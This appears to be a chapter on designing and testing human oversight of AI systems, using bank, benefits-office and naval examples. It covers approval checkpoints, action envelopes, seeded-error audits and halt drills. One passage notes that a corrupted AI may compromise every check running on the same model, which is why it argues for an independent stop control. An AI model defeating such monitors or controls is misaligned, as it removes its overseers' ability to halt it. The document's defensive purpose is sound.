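In the war zone, the captain could reasonably switch on the automatic defence if its error rates hold up against an enemy trying to confuse it. The captain would then be the real decider of the rule. An officer with a veto might still prevent an obvious mistake, such as firing at a helicopter known to be returning, but the ship's log should not record that officer as having decided each launch.

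In the strait, 99 of every 100 objects the same system would fire at are not missiles, so the automatic defence is unacceptable there. The officer still has only 43 seconds for a review that takes 60.

### When neither a person nor a machine should decide

The strait case shows that a lack of time for human review doesn't mean the machine has to take the action, though people often argue that it does. Evidence that a person would decide badly is not evidence that the machine would decide well, so an organisation needs separate evidence for each. Nobody should take the decision in this way if the organisation can't provide either, nobody can undo a mistake, and no rule made in advance is good enough.

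Ghanem comes close to this verdict, because the machine can't take actions that fall outside the envelope and can't wait for approval. That is enough for many software actions, because refusing to automate them means they don't happen. On the ship, refusing to automate returns the decision to an officer who can't make it either, so the verdict must also rule out the hurried human decision.

The problem also arises in hiring. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) studies automated job interviews in which the system withholds its assessment if the evidence is insufficient or its conclusions are inconsistent. The study warns that deferring in this way is not the same as effective human oversight and may simply move the uncertainty to another part of recruitment. Suppose a bad connection cut off a candidate's answers, and the system passes the case to a recruiter, who gets the same incomplete transcript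 and three minutes to read it. The employer should repeat the interview, because neither the system nor the recruiter has enough evidence to decide.

Adding a person to such a setting can do harm. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people may defer too much to the machine while its designers rely too much on people to make it safe, and conclude that a bad arrangement with a human may be as harmful as one without a human. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may sometimes be unable to provide oversight, and that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. They leave open what organisations and regulators should do where meaningful oversight is impossible.

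The verdict applies to the choices the navy made before the ship entered the strait. The navy had weeks to decide whether to send the ship, how close to the coast it should sail and which defences it should carry, so it could have avoided creating a decision that nobody could make well. Critics can object that refusing to decide is also a decision, because if a missile really is approaching, the ship will be hit unless somebody fires. That is true once the ship is in the strait, and the captain will then have to choose the least bad option.

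The verdict is also open to abuse. A manager who dislikes a slow process might declare that no person could do the job, or an opponent of AI might declare the same of every machine. The assessor should ask both for the measurements behind the claim, including what happened when the organisation gave people more time or better evidence. Ghanem wants the person who accepts the remaining risk to be independent of the team that builds or runs the system. That person should also have the power to refuse to use the system, since the officer on duty will encounter the problem too late to avoid it.

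## Changing a setting that fails and testing the result

Before giving up on a system, an organisation can often change the setting so that a person really decides. The right change depends on which feature of the setting failed, and every change has drawbacks.

| What fails | What to change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| There is too little time for a review | Let the machine act within an action envelope | Mistakes inside the limits take effect before anyone looks |
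| There are too many cases | Ask for fewer approvals, check samples or cap the intake | Some cases get no review, or people wait longer |
| Nobody can check the advice | Add an independent test, or have a person do the task | The price of the test, or most of the time the AI saved |
| Nobody can undo the action | Release it in stages, delay it or build an undo | Slower results |

### An action envelope when time is short

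The bank employee in the earlier example has 60 seconds to review a suspicious transfer and needs 135. The bank could instead let its AI system hold transfers without asking, within these limits (invented figures):

- It may hold a transfer but never cancel it.
- It may hold at most 40 transfers an hour.
- It may not hold salaries or house purchases.
- Each hold ends after two hours unless an employee extends it.

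The limit of 40 reviews an hour is based on the staff available. At 135 seconds each, 40 reviews take 90 minutes, or 75% of two employees' time. The employees now have up to two hours to decide whether a transfer is honest, and the machine only pauses it.

Ghanem gives the example of security software that blocks a suspicious source of traffic and lifts the block automatically after a set time. This limits the harm from a mistaken block that nobody notices. But it also ends correct blocks, and at the bank a fraudster gets the money after two hours if employees are too busy to check the transfer. The bank might release small transfers when the time runs out, but keep holding large ones and alert a manager.

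The permission should also expire. If it lapses after 90 days, a manager has to review the mistaken holds before renewing it, and an outdated limit can't stay in force just because everyone forgot about it.

The limits must also work even if the AI ignores them. Srivastava gives the example of a check on the company's server that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the AI model writes. An assessor can test the bank's envelope by making the system attempt a 41st hold. Hsu and colleagues point out that a control can appear in the documents but be missing from the running software.

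### What authority people keep over a rule

When people set rules instead of deciding each case, they can still write and change the limits, stop the machine and answer complaints, but they can no longer judge a case before the machine acts. Ghanem divides the remaining authority between a supervisor, who adjusts the limits within company policy and checks samples, and an accountable owner, who sets the policy and answers for the results. At the bank, the fraud manager could cut the limit from 40 holds an hour to 30 when staff are ill, but a director would decide whether the system may hold salary payments. Ghanem wants the organisation to record who approved each widening of the limits.

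The director can also be a decider in name only, for example by signing 40 pages of settings without understanding them. An assessor can test this by showing the director ten unfamiliar transfers and asking what the system would do with each. If the director can't say, the person who wrote the settings made the decision.

The main objection to deciding by rule is still that some cases will be ones nobody foresaw. Suppose an abusive man changes the bank details on his former partner's benefit claim. The claim is under £100 and she has never been overpaid, so under the manager's rule the money goes to him without review. A clerk who read the file might have noticed that the account changed in the week she moved out.

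Defenders of rules can reply that a rule may send unusual cases to a person, but this works only if somebody has thought of the unusual feature, such as a recent change of bank details. Nothing the rule checked marked this claim as unusual, so the office would learn of it only from a complaint or a random check, after the man had the money. The manager could then add a condition that protects later claimants. The objection is much weaker against the bank's holds, where a customer whose case nobody foresaw loses only two hours.

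### Choosing what to approve

When people are asked to approve too much, the organisation can ask for approval less often and at better-chosen points. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, takes this approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The agency accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so the framework relies on human approval at checkpoints.

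High-stakes checkpoints cover actions such as editing sensitive data and making final decisions in fields like healthcare. Checkpoints for irreversible actions cover permanent deletions, payments and messages, among others. A checkpoint for unusual behaviour might stop a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain price.

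IMDA also says that approval requests should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. A yes or no may be enough for a simple action, but a person reviewing an agent's plan may do better to edit it. Organisations should train reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy, and regularly audit their approvals.

If the agent writes the request, the request should link to the original records. IMDA's revised version of May 2026 says that requests should also include useful data such as the risk of the action. For high-risk actions, it suggests that reviewers may have to give a written reason whether they approve or refuse. This removes the imbalance that Sterz and colleagues noticed in workplaces where only a refusal needs a report. The revised version also recommends refusing an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable or no policy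 covers it. That is sensible for an agent asking to delete files, but not for one that controls a patient's oxygen, because doing nothing may be more dangerous there.

The revision describes how the technology company Tencent applies checkpoints to its coding agent. Reading files needs no approval, and permission to edit them lasts for one session. Permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command, so a developer may be relying on an approval from months ago. To reduce this risk, the agent asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles an approved one. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps the developer understand the request, though the explanation may be wrong.

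Singapore's Government Technology Agency found another way to reduce approvals. It lets developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, where the agents can carry out some commands without asking because the commands are less dangerous there.

### Sampling and intake caps

Sampling helps when people can correct mistakes afterwards. On the benefits office's busy day, 600 claims arrive, 30 of the AI system's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers have time for 180 proper reviews. If they rush through all 600, they catch six errors. If they read a random 180 properly, they see about nine errors and catch about six of them. Random sampling alone catches no more errors than rushing, but the office now knows which claims somebody has read properly.

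Choosing which claims to review catches more errors. Suppose a fixed rule picks out 150 of the day's 600 claims because they have missing documents or recent changes of household, and these contain 15 of the day's 30 errors. The reviewers catch ten of the 15. They can spend their remaining time on a random 30 of the other 450 claims, which should contain about one error. Over 20 working days, the random sample covers 600 claims with about 20 errors, and the reviewers find about 13. Since they catch two in three, the manager can estimate that about 3.3% of the claims outside the rule are wrong. Without the random sample, the office would not know how many errors the rule was missing.

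People who check AI output also seem to prefer choosing what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or making sure that borderline answers were graded fairly. The study is small, and these findings are participants' opinions, not measurements of how many mistakes they caught.

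Naito proposes an intake cap, which limits the work itself, for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit. The institution would estimate the work in each submission from features a computer can count, such as pages, claims and cited references, and admit submissions up to a fixed total. This avoids having to judge their content to decide which ones get in. If an AI did that, the institution would depend on the judgement its reviewers are there to check, and if staff did it, they would use up the time the cap was supposed to save. One option for anyone above the cap is a waiting period tied to their identity. Capping only the number of submissions is simpler, but the total work can still grow if each one gets longer.

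Naito acknowledges that a cap may delay people with urgent cases, burden some groups more than others and raise privacy and due process problems. In a simulation with assumed figures, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. The advantage usually disappeared if the scheme's effect on the workload faded within about six years.

A benefits office can't reasonably turn away people who need money for food, but it can limit what its own AI produces. For example, it can let an agent send each clerk no more than 50 requests a day. When the agent reaches the limit, it must wait, and the burden falls on the office instead of on claimants.

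### When nobody can check the advice

If a reviewer can't check the advice, the organisation can buy or build an independent way to check it. For example, the benefits office might pay for direct access to employers' payroll records. The records would settle disputes about income but not about whether a couple have really separated.

For questions like that, the office can return the task to a person. Suppose 30 of the 180 claims on a normal day depend on a disputed separation. A clerk takes 20 minutes to decide each of those without a recommendation and six minutes to review each of the other 150. The total is 1,500 minutes a day, and the three clerks have 1,080. Five clerks could do the work with some time to spare. The office could reduce the time needed by having the AI collect and sort the documents for the disputed claims without recommending an answer, but the clerks would then need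 to check that it had left nothing out.

### When nobody can undo the action

Releasing a change in stages limits how many people a mistake can reach. Suppose the benefits office has 50,000 claimants and a new version of its AI system would wrongly stop 2% of payments. Switching everyone at once would stop payments to about 1,000 people, while starting with 500 claimants would affect about ten and let the office repair the system before going further. But a small group can miss rare faults. If the system wrongly stops one payment in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 claimants is affected. The office must also wait long enough for people to notice missing payments before it expands the release.

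Singapore's Government Technology Agency released coding agents in stages, according to IMDA. In the first phase, which began in October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. The agency prepared central logging and other controls during that phase, then began extending access to other agencies and later to contractors.

A delay can make a permanent action reversible for a while. For example, a company can mark records as deleted and erase them 30 days later, but it then keeps personal data for a month longer than it needs to.

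An undo is usually less of a burden than a delay, as the example of the duplicate records showed, but the organisation must test that it works quickly enough. If restoring a database takes nine hours and the business can survive only four hours without it, the deletion is irreversible in practice, even with a backup.

### What override rates can prove

After the changes, the assessor needs evidence that people now make the decisions. The easiest evidence to collect is the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change the AI's recommendation. IMDA advises organisations to track this rate because a low one may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The rate is much more informative when compared with the AI's error rate.

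Suppose an office handles 2,000 cases and the AI is wrong in 5% of them. Those cases contain 100 errors. If reviewers made eight overrides, then

share of errors caught ≤ 8 ÷ 100 = 8%

They caught at most eight errors, because catching one means overriding it. They may have caught fewer, since some overrides may have reversed good advice.

The error rate has to be estimated from an audit, which adds uncertainty. If auditors found ten errors in a random 200 cases, the true rate is probably between about 2.7% and 9%, or about 55 to 180 errors in the 2,000 cases. Even at 55, the estimate most favourable to the office, the reviewers caught at most 15% of the errors, so the office fails.

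The calculation can show that reviewers missed errors, but not that they caught them. If reviewers made 150 overrides, they might have caught all 100 errors or none. The calculation also needs enough cases. In 20 cases at a 5% error rate, there is a 36% chance that the reviewer met no errors, so a reviewer who made no overrides may still have been reviewing, although Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't.

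### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

An assessor can measure the catch rate directly by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. If reviewers catch 45 of 60, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. With 240 seeded errors and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%.

The office can use the same method to test whether a change worked. If reviewers caught 30 of 60 before the office reduced their caseload and 45 of 60 afterwards, the measured improvement is 25 percentage points, but the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 points. The office can be fairly confident that reviewing got better, but it can't tell precisely by how much.

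Besides making the seeded errors realistic, the assessor should take several precautions:

- The software must stop a seeded case from taking effect, so that no payment goes out on a false claim.
- Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not where.
- The assessor should count how often reviewers reject correct cases too, because someone who refuses everything catches every error.
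- The office should keep the seeded cases secret and replace them regularly, as Ghanem advises, since opponents could learn from them.

Seeding also takes up six hours of review time for sixty cases at six minutes each. It may make the reviewers look slightly better than they are, because it makes errors more common.

An assessor should compare the two tests. Suppose the reviewers with eight overrides in 2,000 cases also caught 75% of the seeded errors. They missed at least 92% of the AI's own errors but only 25% of the seeded ones, so their coincident-failure ratio is at least 92 ÷ 25, or about 3.7. Either the seeded errors were too easy or the reviewers share the AI's blind spots, and in both cases the 75% is weak evidence of how well they catch errors in their daily work.

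### Time, disagreements and halt drills

Time per case is most useful when the assessor compares it with file length. If reviewers spend 90 seconds on both a two-page claim and a 40-page one, they are probably not reading the long one. IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, because their oversight may have failed. But a clerk who overrides 6% of recommendations when colleagues override 0.4% may be the only one reading the files. The office should audit that clerk's cases before retraining anyone.

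Cases where reviewers disagree with the AI show whether they have the power to decide as well as the knowledge. The assessor can list every override and trace what happened next. If managers restored the AI's answer in 31 of 40 cases, the assessor should find out why. An independent audit of the 40 cases would show whether the reviewers were wrong. If they were mostly right, the office lets them override the AI but hasn't given them the authority to make the final decision.

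The equivalent test for people who supervise a machine that acts by itself is a halt drill. Suppose an agent sends claimants 20 emails a minute, and an assessor makes it start sending harmless wrong ones to test addresses. The supervisor takes six minutes to notice and two to find the stop control, and emails already in the queue keep going out for another minute. The agent sends 180 wrong emails in those nine minutes. If the office can tolerate only 50, it must limit the agent to five a minute or help the supervisor notice sooner. The drill should test, without warning, whoever is on duty, including at night.

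The stop control must not depend on the AI it stops. Ghanem argues that an attacker who has corrupted an AI system may have corrupted every check that runs on the same model, so a halt triggered from outside the system may be the only control left. A simple program can trigger the halt, but a person must set its thresholds and be accountable for them.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who pass these tests in the first month may fail them a year later, because people can lose skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence from medicine is a 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help find growths. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than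 2,000 colonoscopies, then used the AI for some examinations and not others.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not remove. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in total afterwards, compared with 795 before, so haste or tiredness may explain some of the drop. Three months is a short time, and the result may not apply to less experienced doctors or to other kinds of work. The study measured how many patients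 had an adenoma found, not how many later developed cancer. Still, the result is a reason to measure reviewers' unaided performance repeatedly, since people who get worse at the task probably also get worse at checking the machine.

IMDA adds that new staff may never acquire the skill if agents take over the entry-level tasks they would have learned from, and that the organisation may then be unable to work by hand when the agents fail. Ghanem recommends regular practice without the machine. If the benefits clerks decide one claim in 20 unaided, they will do nine a day this way. Each takes 14 minutes longer than a review, so the practice adds 126 minutes a day, or 12% of their working time. An office that doesn't include this time in its staffing plan will probably cancel the practice in the first busy week.

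### When to test again

Test results come from one model, one workload and one group of reviewers. Srivastava therefore proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the things it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Hsu and colleagues similarly distinguish changes that void earlier results, changes that need some retesting and changes that don't matter. Neither proposal has field evidence to support it, but both take less work than repeating every test after every change.

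| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The AI model, its tools or its data | The AI's error rate, the catch rate for its own errors and the limits of the envelope |
| The number or length of cases | Waiting time, time per case and the catch rate at the new workload |
| The reviewers | Seeded errors, with and without the AI's help |
| A competitor or opponent gets faster | The real decision window and any limits that managers have relaxed |

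A new model needs a test even if it is more accurate, because its remaining errors may be of a kind the reviewers have never seen. Suppliers may update a model without telling the customer, so the contract should require notice. A fixed expiry date gives some protection if the supplier fails to give it.

A modest rise in volume can make waits much longer. In the earlier example of a single queue, 10% more cases would raise the share of time the reviewer is busy from 80% to 88%, and the average wait from 24 minutes to 44. An office that retests only after the workload doubles will have missed the point at which decisions started to come too late.

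Pressure from a faster rival is harder to notice because it can arise without any change inside the system. Suppose a competing bank releases all transfers immediately, and the bank with the action envelope shortens its holds from two hours to 30 minutes to keep its customers. The same two employees review transfers under the same job description, but the percentage of holds that end without a human decision rises from 2% to 15%, or six of the 40 holds each hour (invented figures). The director should see this percentage each time they renew the envelope.
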